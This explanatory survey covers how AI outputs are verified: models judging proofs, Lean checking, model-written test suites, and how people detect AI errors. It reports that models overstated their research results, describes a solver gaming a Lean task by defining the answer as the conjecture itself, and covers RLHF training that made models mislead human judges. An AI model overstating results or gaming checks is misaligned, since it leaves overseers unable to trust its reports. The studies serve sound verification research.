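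A model's ability to judge solutions does not always fall faster than its ability to solve problems, as the results for Claude Sonnet 4 show. Only 4 of its 72 solutions (5.6%) were entirely correct, yet it judged whole solutions with a balanced accuracy of 78.2%, or 0.56 after correction for guessing. Judging whole solutions was easier because it only had to find something wrong with a bad solution, not the real error. When it had to identify the first wrong step, its balanced accuracy was 53.5%. Most of the solutions it judged came from other models.

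Even so, Claude could not have used this skill to produce reliable proofs. Its scores imply that it accepted about 98% of correct solutions and 41% of wrong ones. Only 5.6% of its own solutions were correct, so if it accepted them at the same rates, only about 12% of those it accepted would be correct.

Having the right final answers does not solve this problem, because a model can reach them through unsound reasoning. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested 29 models on 200 new problems written by olympiad medalists, each with a short answer that a program could check. They then used four model judges to look for unsound reasoning, such as generalizing from a few examples. Requiring sound steps as well as a correct answer lowered accuracy by up to 65.5 percentage points, and o1's accuracy fell to 8.0%.

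Those judges agreed well with human labels on a development set, although the judge for calculation errors was right only 71% of the time. Sheng and colleagues did not test whether each solver could recognize the flaws in its own solutions, so their results only suggest a gap between solving and judging.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Judges are hardest to test on unsolved problems because there is no answer key. *UQ* (2025) collected 500 unanswered questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Before using models to filter candidate answers, the researchers tested the filters on 500 questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects. o3 answered 20% of these correctly, and its verdicts on other models' answers were right 65% of the time. The researchers also found that judging improved faster than solving as models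 got stronger.

A judging accuracy of 65% sounds much better than a solve rate of 20%, but guessing is enough to explain it. In the sample of 500 candidate answers used to compare filters, the published scores imply that only 65 were correct. A judge that rejected everything would therefore have been right 87% of the time, more often than any of the filters. The true and false positive rates, calculated from the same scores, are more informative:

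| Filter | Answers accepted | Correct answers among them | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 445 | 59 | 91% | 89% | 13% |
| o3-mini, simple prompt | 441 | 63 | 97% | 87% | 14% |
| o3, simple prompt | 246 | 51 | 78% | 45% | 21% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated checks | 40 | 16 | 25% | 6% | 40% |

Claude's verdicts contained almost no information. o3's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by about 0.34 (Youden's J). This is higher than its solve rate of 0.20, so o3 judged somewhat better than it solved, but the advantage was far smaller than the raw scores suggest.

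The filter in the last row required each answer to pass three kinds of check. The judge first guessed the question from the answer and compared its guess with the real question, then looked for errors of fact and logic, and finally judged whether the answer was correct. Each check ran three times with each model, and the filter rejected any answer that failed even once. This tripled precision from an initial 13%, but most accepted answers were still wrong, and the filter rejected three-quarters of all correct answers.

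Adding more checks did not reliably help. When o3 worked alone, running each check five times instead of three lowered precision from 31% to 26% and the true positive rate from 34% to 25%. The choice of filter also changed which model appeared to be the best solver. Four different models came first under at least one filter, so someone comparing models in a field without an answer key could easily choose the wrong one.

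At least one answer passed the filter for 144 of the 500 unsolved questions. Experts and the people who had asked the questions checked answers to 91 of these and found correct ones for 10. Showing that an answer is wrong is easier than showing that it is right, so failures are probably overrepresented among the checked questions. The success rate for all 144 would be 7% if none of the other 53 had a correct answer and 44% if all of them did. A common fault was citing a publication that did not exist, which the filter's models could not detect because they did not search for it.

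Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, applied a similar filter to unsolved problems in mathematics. In December 2025 they gave an AI agent called Aletheia the 700 problems then marked as open in the Erdős database. The agent, which uses Gemini Deep Think, wrote solutions and checked them in ordinary mathematical prose, and 212 passed its own check. Mathematicians then graded the results:

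| Outcome | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| Passed the model's check | 212 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but answered a question Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 |

Of the 200 solutions that the mathematicians could grade, 31.5% were technically correct and 6.5% answered the intended question. Nobody checked the other 488 attempts, so the model's solve rate and the number of correct solutions it rejected are unknown. Its false positive rate was at least 22%, because it accepted 137 wrong solutions and there were at most 625 in total, even if all 488 unchecked attempts were wrong. The sweep suggests that the model was better at generating convincing solutions than at judging them, but the size of that gap can't be calculated from these results.

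Unlike the 137 flawed solutions, most of the 50 misdirected ones arose because Aletheia misread a technical term, having not been given the definitions listed on the website. The rest arose because the website or Erdős himself had stated the problem incorrectly. A verifier that compares a proof with the problem as written will accept such a solution, however carefully it checks the mathematics. The mathematicians spent the most time determining whether solutions addressed the intended problem and searching for earlier solutions, rather than checking the proofs.

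They also disagreed about what counted as correct. Four of five mathematicians accepted a solution that called an important step "standard", but the fifth rejected it as insufficiently rigorous, and discussion didn't resolve the disagreement. Feng and colleagues used a different version of the proof in their paper. When experts disagree about a borderline proof, a model's assessment that differs from one expert's isn't clearly wrong.

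Of the 13 useful answers, 9 already had solutions in the literature. *Erdős 397*, which Aletheia and later GPT-5.2 Pro both solved, closely matched a problem from a 2012 Chinese team selection test. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the January 2026 results on Erdős problems are generally regarded as low-hanging fruit. An "open" problem may therefore be familiar to a model, and solving it is weak evidence of how the model would do in a subject it had hardly seen. These figures also describe a system from late 2025. Within months, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved the 60-year-old problem that Liam Price gave it, so a new sweep would probably find more correct solutions.

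### Open-ended research

Research tasks often lack both an answer key and a precise specification, so the model must judge its own results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

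Kirgis and colleagues found in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) that AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results.

Both studies tested recent models on work close to real research, but they only suggest a gap between the models' ability to produce work and their ability to judge it. A model might overstate a result because it can't detect the weakness, or because it has learned to write confident reports. To separate these explanations, researchers could show the model the same experiments under another author's name and ask how much improvement they support. If it gave an accurate figure, the problem would be its reporting rather than its judgment.

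## Tests, proofs and experiments as outside checks

A model that judges an answer may share the misconception behind it, even if a different model wrote the answer. Running a program, checking a formal proof or measuring a physical object avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on any model's judgment. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, counts a check as objective only if its errors are unrelated to those of the system under test. Measurements and program outputs meet this condition, but another model's answer doesn't, even though it comes from outside the system.

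Such checks are narrow, though. Each one confirms a particular claim about a candidate, and somebody has to choose the claim.

### Running the code

A program passes a *test suite*, or set of unit tests, if it produces the expected output for every test input. It may still produce wrong outputs for other inputs, and the expected outputs themselves may be wrong.

If the test inputs are a random sample of those the program will receive in use, a program that fails on a share f of inputs passes n tests with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. A program that fails on one input in a thousand has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 such tests, and a 95% chance of exposing the fault requires about 3,000. Exposing the Pentium's division flaw with the same probability would have taken about 27 billion random divisions.

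Programmers therefore pick inputs likely to make a program fail, such as an empty list or a negative number. This works only if they guess correctly where the faults are. The original tests for CodeGen-6B's faulty program, for example, included no fractions.

Some checks can confirm an answer without showing that it is complete. Substituting x = 2 into x² = 4 proves that 2 is a solution but doesn't reveal that −2 is missing. Yin calls this the *completeness blind spot*. A good checker can also receive the wrong question. In one of Yin's cases, a checker got all 42 of its own test cases right, but the model it was checking had sent it the wrong subproblems.

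### Checking a proof with Lean

Lean needs definitions, a formal statement of the theorem and a proof. People and models usually write the proof with *tactics*, commands that fill in routine details. Lean expands these into a fully detailed proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems. A bug in a tactic does little harm, because the kernel rejects the faulty steps the tactic produces. Unlike a test suite, a proof about all whole numbers covers every one of them.

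According to Lean's reference manual, the check also detects gaps the writer has marked with the placeholder "sorry". But a pass is meaningful only if the formal statement expresses what its writer intended, and if the imported libraries contain nothing deceptive and add no unsound axioms.

The kernel can have bugs too. The Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a recent soundness bug, which could let Lean accept a false theorem. Independent programmers have written several other kernels for Lean, so a cautious user can check the same proof with more than one.

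A model that writes a proof might also cheat. Lean code can perform arbitrary actions when it runs, and Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator as the "gold standard" against malicious proofs. Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes a trick that comparator alone can't stop. Suppose the task is to settle a conjecture by writing a statement P and proving that P is equivalent to it. The person setting the task hopes that P will be "true" or "false", but the solver can define P as the conjecture itself, which makes the proof valid but leaves the conjecture unsettled.

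### What people checked in the mathematics of 2026

The effort needed to check that year's AI results varied enormously. The result on the Jacobian conjecture was among the easiest to check. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another. A number called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point, and wherever it isn't zero, the map can be reversed locally. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map has a polynomial inverse.

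In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in three dimensions. Writing t for 1 + xy, it sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

first = t³z + y²t(4 + 3xy)

second = y + 3xt²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A reader can confirm the first point in seconds, because the output reduces to (z, 0, 0) when x and y are zero.

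Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) and explained why finding the map was so much harder. All 1,299 possible nonconstant terms of the determinant had to vanish, but a polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* confirms the result with a few lines of code. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it in Isabelle, another proof assistant, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

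A model's opinion was much less useful. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the discovery, what mathematicians had believed before it. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. Its training data probably predated the discovery, but a user could verify the counterexample by arithmetic without knowing that.

The unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946, limits how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It concerns how the number of pairs grows as n increases without limit, so a disproof needs an argument covering infinitely many arrangements of points, not a single counterexample. An internal OpenAI model produced such an argument in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified it (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, May 2026).

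A computer can follow an argument in a person's place, though this sometimes takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. When the company asked the mathematician who writes the Xena blog to check it, his computer ran out of memory. He could check the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

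A computer had already checked OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, but people still had weeks of work to do. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the hard question for the five-member expert review committee was whether the theorem proved was the one announced. On November 3 the committee was still comparing the definitions and problem statement with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the prose version. The formal proof went online a week later, according to *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026).

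The committee found that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues therefore wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, an omission that proof checkers are not designed to detect.

### Stating the right theorem

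Lecture notes from MIT (2026) use the term *specification risk* for the danger that a formal statement differs from what its writer meant. This can happen even in a two-line statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but is false because it lets the numbers be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

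Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but nobody could prove it, so someone would soon notice the mistake. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous. If someone mistyped a condition so that no numbers met it, the theorem would be true because there was nothing to check, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

A formal proof may also cover only part of a paper. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who heard that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the conjecture.

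Some statements are too long for most people to check. The company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that its writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which fit none of the regular families. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. This reasoning does not rule out mistakes that make a theorem weaker.

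Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean versions of research papers, similarly warns that people still need to verify that the formal statements match the originals, even though Lean has checked the proofs.

### When models write the tests

A user who can't write a specification may ask a model for one. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen and colleagues tested how well this works for short Python problems. They collected 2,464 programs for 164 problems, and 1,560 of the programs passed a rigorous set of tests. Each model judged the programs and also wrote a test suite for each problem from the description alone. The judging score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate.

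| Model | Judging score (F1) | Correct programs its tests accepted | Wrong programs its tests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.76 | 33.1% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.85 | 18.6% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.74 | 28.9% | 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.90 | 42.2% | 96.6% |

The judging scores are less impressive than they look, because 63% of the programs were correct and a judge that accepted every program would have had an F1 of 0.78, higher than two of these models. The largest model did distinguish correct from incorrect programs better by judging them than by writing tests. Its F1 implies a Youden's J of at least 0.59 for judging, compared with 0.39 for its tests.

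The tests were mostly wrong rather than just strict. In a related experiment with the 14-billion-parameter model, 70% of the suites ran properly but rejected the reference solution because an expected output was wrong. A single wrong expected output makes a suite reject every correct program. If a model gets each expected output right 90% of the time, all ten outputs in a ten-test suite will be right only 35% of the time.

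When the tests contain a mistake, generating more candidate programs doesn't help. Correct programs keep failing, and the first program to pass may contain the same mistake as the tests.

Stronger models had the same difficulty. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.1 produced tests that accepted 36% of correct programs, and Claude Opus 4.8 produced tests that accepted 44%. On a sample of 80 problems, reasoning raised Opus's rate from 49% to 79% but did not improve GPT-5.1's.

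To avoid test suites that reject correct programs, Chen and colleagues run each suite on a program already known to be correct and discard the suite if it rejects that program. For the four Qwen models, this lowered the share of correct programs rejected from 58–81% to 1–5%, but it left only 20–39% of the suites. For Mistral-7B, a weaker model, it left only 5%, and a quarter of those accepted every program.

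The researchers repaired many of the discarded suites by running the known correct program on each test input and replacing any wrong expected output with the program's result. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still rejected about 95% of wrong programs. The model had therefore chosen good inputs but miscalculated the outputs. Most of the remaining failures came from requirements the model had invented, such as an error message that was not in the problem statement.

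Both methods need a correct program, which is often what the user is looking for. They are most useful when someone already has a slow version of a program and wants a faster one. The tests may also favor programs that resemble those used to measure them. Repaired suites rejected 3.6% of correct programs written by Qwen models, but 7.5% of those from other model families.

### Why outsiders may not see what is missing

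Reviewing a specification is harder than reviewing an answer in one respect, because the reviewer must notice what is missing. Chen and colleagues tested models on this with lists of words that share a meaning. They either added two wrong words to a correct list or removed two right ones, then asked the models to repair it. Qwen2.5-7B caught 71% of the added words but restored only 10% of the missing ones. The 72-billion-parameter version restored 38%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary words for each list that was already complete.

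These were word lists, so the figures may not carry over to test suites or theorems. The reason for the difference probably does carry over, because a reviewer has to think of a missing step in a solution to notice it, just as with a missing entry in a list.

Thinking of the right test takes knowledge of the subject. Suppose a model writes tests for a program that sizes steel columns. An engineer would look for a test with a long, thin column, because such columns buckle under loads that a short one would carry easily. If that test were missing, someone who had never heard of buckling would see twenty sensible-looking tests pass and not notice the gap. They also couldn't tell whether the tests' expected values were right. The Yang–Mills committee could write stronger tests only because its members already knew the conditions the theory had to satisfy.

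Models handle a specification much better when it can be written as a short rule. The three smaller Qwen models had F1 scores of 0.26 to 0.48 when asked to list the words in a given set that met a condition, such as containing a double letter, but scored at least 0.98 when asked to write a program that applied the same condition. Such a rule is also easier for an outsider to read than a long list of cases, but no such rule exists for most real software.

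### Physical experiments

An experiment requires a physical version of the candidate, such as a beam or a drug, a procedure for measuring it, and a rule for what counts as a pass. A pass shows that the samples met the rule under the test conditions, within the accuracy of the measurement. It does not show how the candidate will behave under other conditions or over a longer time, so a beam that carries its design load for a day may still crack after ten years of traffic.

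Experiments can also pass a bad candidate by chance. Suppose 1% of proposed drugs work, and a trial passes 90% of those and 2.5% of the rest. Only 27% of the drugs that pass work. If they must also pass a second trial with new patients, the figure rises to 93%. Chance errors in separate groups of patients are independent, so repeating a trial is usually much more informative than asking another language model.

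Repeating a trial doesn't correct a flaw in its design. In *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, Hullman (2026) discusses a thought experiment in which Tao asks how comfortable people would be with an AI-designed cancer treatment that nobody understands. The treatment has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally precedes approval. The worry is that it may have passed because the AI exploited a weakness in the trial. For example, if the trial measured tumor size, a search through many drugs might find one that shrinks tumors without helping patients live longer. That drug would also pass a second trial that used the same measure.

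### Where outside checks are cheap, slow or missing

Reddy M and Karmakar argue that checks that are easy to run, reliable and hard to exploit exist only for formal proofs, running programs and games with fixed rules. Nobody knows how to turn a claim such as "this drug target is promising" into a statement that a proof checker could settle. Yin argues that evidence can confirm a medical diagnosis, but no check can guarantee that the doctor has considered every possibility.

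Most technical subjects don't fit neatly into one category, because different parts of the same job need different checks.

| Subject | Cheap check | Slow or costly check | No decisive check in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Running a proof checker | Comparing a long formal statement with its intended meaning | Whether a new definition will prove useful |
| Software | Running tests | Trials with real users | Whether the requirements cover every future need |
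| Structural engineering | Confirming that the forces at each joint balance | Load tests and material tests | Behavior under conditions nobody anticipated |
| Medicine | Checking units and dose calculations | Clinical trials | Which treatment would be best for one particular patient |
| Law | Confirming that a cited provision exists | Waiting for a court to rule | How a court will decide a new question |

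A quick check can make an answer look better supported than it is. A legal opinion may cite only real provisions and still misapply all of them, as GPT-4.1 sometimes did in the Polish exam. In law, unlike the other subjects, even the slow check is a human judgment rather than a measurement.

When outside checks take too much time or money to run on every answer, people can check a sample and use the results to correct a judge that is easier to run. Reddy M and Karmakar tested this in programming. They first trained a model to score well with a fixed learned judge. The judge's scores rose, but running the programs showed that real performance had fallen by 90%. They then repeated the training, this time running 10% of the programs and retraining the judge on the results. Real performance ended up six times as high as with the fixed judge, and also higher than when a language model supplied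 the same number of labels. But running a program takes only seconds. If each result took a year of clinical trials, the model would have moved on to new kinds of answers by the time the judge could be retrained.

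## What users can check for themselves

Most people who ask a language model a technical question read the answer and decide whether to rely on it, without ever running a proof checker or a clinical trial. Even if they don't know the subject, they can notice how well the answer reads, how confident it sounds and what it cites. They can also ask again or try a second model.

Users can also try to learn enough to work out the answer themselves. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested how well capable outsiders can do this with *GPQA*, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the subject answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among four options would have scored 25%. The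 question writers earned bonuses when outsiders failed, so ordinary questions are probably easier to look up.

Such an outsider could check a model's answer by working out their own and seeing whether the two match. If their mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong options, they would accept 34% of correct answers and 22% of wrong ones, so half an hour of work would give a Youden's J of only 0.12.

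### Judging an answer by its explanation

Most users spend much less time and rely on the explanation that comes with the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well this works with 301 people in the United States, most of them without specialist knowledge. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, a probability that chatbot users normally don't see.

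The last two columns below give the chance that a correct answer received a higher rating than a wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. They cover the participants who read the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model and questions | Answers that were correct | People's ratings | Model's internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, academic multiple choice | 55% | 59% | 75% |
| PaLM 2, academic multiple choice | 50% | 60% | 75% |
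| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 59% | 78% |

People did only slightly better than chance. The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were correct, but the explanations did not convey it.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

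Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In a second experiment, some answers came with a full explanation and others with only a short statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People trusted the full explanations more, but they rated a correct answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with them and 57% of the time with the short statements.

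These models are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. Newer models would get more of the questions right, but that alone wouldn't help readers identify the remaining errors.

### Fluency, stated confidence and citations

Fluency is little help in telling right answers from wrong ones because it hardly differs between them. In a German study that Yesil (2026) describes in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, physicians gave true and false AI-written research summaries nearly the same ratings for grammar (3.40 and 3.43) and structure (3.23 and 3.20). DHInsights, a health-technology publication, describes an MIT experiment in which lay readers compared answers to medical questions without knowing who had written them. They found the AI answers more thorough and easier to understand than physicians' answers, and preferred them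 even when the advice was incorrect.

Stated confidence could be a better cue if it reflected the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only people's ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when it was low. These ratings tracked correctness better, but people's own answers to the questions did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give them a better one.

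Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found almost no benefit from similar rewording. They ranked answers by three measures of the model's confidence and made the least confident ones sound uncertain. This usually worked no better than making all or none of the answers sound uncertain. The two studies used different models and questions, and the judges in this part of Zhu and colleagues' work were language models. Hedging can help only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and this varies. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports a study in which four chatbots, like the human participants, overestimated how well they would do on tasks such as trivia and predicting football results.

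Citations give a reader something definite to look up. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, divides the work of verifying a medical answer into three steps:

1. Confirm that the cited sources exist and contain what the answer attributes to them.
2. Confirm that the answer interprets them correctly, including their limitations and any conflicting evidence.
3. Confirm that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits this particular patient.

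A careful outsider can do much of the first step, but the other two require medical knowledge. The first step is also a weaker test of the answer than one might expect, because an answer with false citations may still be right. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 did at least as well as senior trainees on an orthopaedic surgery exam, yet a third of its references were invented or misrepresented their sources, including references for correct and otherwise well-reasoned answers.

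### Asking again, or asking another model

Asking a model the same question again catches only random errors. Asking a second model may help more, even if it shares some of the first model's errors.

For example, suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a second model agrees with 90% of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones. When the two agree, the chance that the first model's answer is right rises from 80% to 88%. When they disagree, it falls to 44%. Disagreement therefore changes the odds much more than agreement does, but it leaves the user with no way to choose between the two answers unless they can find a source or an expert.

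### Members of the public using chatbots

In real use, people also choose what to tell the model and which of its suggestions to keep. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read about a medical situation, such as a sudden severe headache, decided what to do, and listed the conditions that might explain it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

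When given the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they did so in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. The participants then listed a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People without an assigned chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Part of the loss came from incomplete descriptions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. But participants also failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, less than five percentage points better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions.

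A user who sees only one reply can't tell whether a slightly different message would have produced the opposite advice. In one pair of conversations, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. A model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, and neither saw the other's reply.

Some participants recognized mistakes and steered the conversation away from them. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Better questions would help with incomplete descriptions, but users would still have to judge the models' suggestions.

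### Physicians checking medical answers

Physicians have the knowledge these participants lacked, but they also follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

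These physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the planted errors sharply reduced accuracy on the altered cases, to about 62%, though these physicians still got most of those cases right. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some of these physicians may never have seen the errors.

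Every physician in that trial had access to AI suggestions, so the trial can't show whether good suggestions helped. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 111 novice medical students that included a group without AI explanations. Misleading explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it.

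Users can miss most of a model's errors. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians reviewed medical information written by GPT-4o in simulated consultations. They noticed only 15.8% of the false or invented statements, and 13% of the clinicians noticed none.

In the German study that Yesil describes, twenty physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery each read four research summaries written by GPT-5, half of which made false claims with plausible explanations. The physicians said they would act on 31 of 40 true summaries and 23 of 40 false ones. The difference between these rates, known as Youden's J, is 0.20, but with so few ratings it could be due to chance. A well-written false summary may contain nothing that a reader could recognize as wrong, so even an excellent physician might need to see the original research.

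Having the original material helps users catch some errors but not others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which clinicians at a children's emergency department reviewed 58 AI-drafted documents. They removed 18 of 22 statements that the patient's record did not support, but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. Someone who knows the patient easily notices an added claim, but can miss a wrong expansion because it appears where they expect the right one. None of the discrepancies left in the final records was serious.

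### Justifications that persuade more than they inform

Zhu and colleagues found no sign that students judge a model's answers more accurately when they see its justification, meaning its account of how it reached the answer. In their study, 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading each judged eight answers to competition problems without the model's justification and eight with it. They were right 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it. The difference, about four judgments out of 152, is too small to show that justifications do harm.

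These students could work out many of the problems themselves. Three language models that had to judge without first writing out their reasoning improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the justifications. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a justification helps most when it contains something the reader would not otherwise know. This conclusion may not apply to human beginners, who also lack that information but may be unable to follow the algebra.

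Training that makes answers more appealing could also make their errors harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce responses that people are likely to approve of. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether the model's answers to questions about long passages, or programs it wrote, were correct. After the training, the model was no better at the tasks but convinced people more often that it was right. Their false positive rate, the share of incorrect responses they judged correct, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programs.

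Zhu and colleagues later found some support for this, though their judges were language models. They looked at wrong answers to school arithmetic that the judges had accepted without seeing a justification. Reading the justification led the judges to reject 71.7% of these answers before the model that wrote them was trained on human preferences, and 60.2% after that training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that smoother writing had removed useful signs of error.

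They also found that the most accurate models tended to write the least helpful justifications. Part of this pattern could arise even if all the models wrote in the same style, because stronger models' mistakes are harder to detect. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having models with different styles justify the same wrong answers.

### Deciding whether to check

People often accept an answer without checking it. *Over-reliance* means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit, whereas some researchers attribute over-reliance to fixed biases in human thinking. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They relied on wrong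 advice less when the explanation was easier to check and when a correct answer paid more.

The idea can be written as a rule. Checking is worthwhile if

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × cost of missing it > cost of checking

Suppose 5% of answers are wrong and a missed error costs $200. A check by an expert who would find 60% of errors is worth $6, or 12 minutes of work at $30 an hour. A check by an outsider who would find only 10% is worth $1, or two minutes, and the outsider needs longer to do it. Skipping the check can therefore be reasonable for someone who is bad at it, and telling people to be more careful won't change that.

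The calculation depends on how often people think the model is wrong. If the expert thinks only 1% of answers are wrong, a check seems worth less than two and a half minutes. Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how often the models answered multiple-choice questions correctly, which would lead them to check too little.

The study of junior clinicians that Ashoo describes seems to contradict this account, because detection did not improve when the clinical stakes were higher. But no real patient was at risk, so the participants' own reasons for checking may not have changed. They may also have tried harder without success, since more effort does not replace missing knowledge in medicine or engineering. The maze experiments avoid that problem because anyone can follow a path through a maze.

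In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, Feigh (2026) uses the term *verification burden* for the time and mental effort people spend determining whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. Feigh, who studies how people work with automated systems, points out that a writer generally knows when a draft is finished, but a checker doesn't know whether an error exists, where it might be or what form it would take, so it is hard to know when to stop. Finding an error starts another round of correcting and rechecking, while finding nothing can feel like wasted time.

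This work can cancel out the time that AI saves. Feigh cites a randomized trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The tools in that trial are now well over a year old, and newer ones may save more time. But the developers' mistaken belief is a reason to time the whole job instead of asking people how long it took.

Better models may also make checkers less alert. Feigh compares the problem to airport security, where inspectors miss rare threats more often than common ones. But fewer errors could still get through overall. If a model's error rate fell from 20% to 2% and the share of errors that users caught fell from 60% to 30%, undetected errors would fall from 8% of answers to 1.4%.

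### Aids that make errors easier to find

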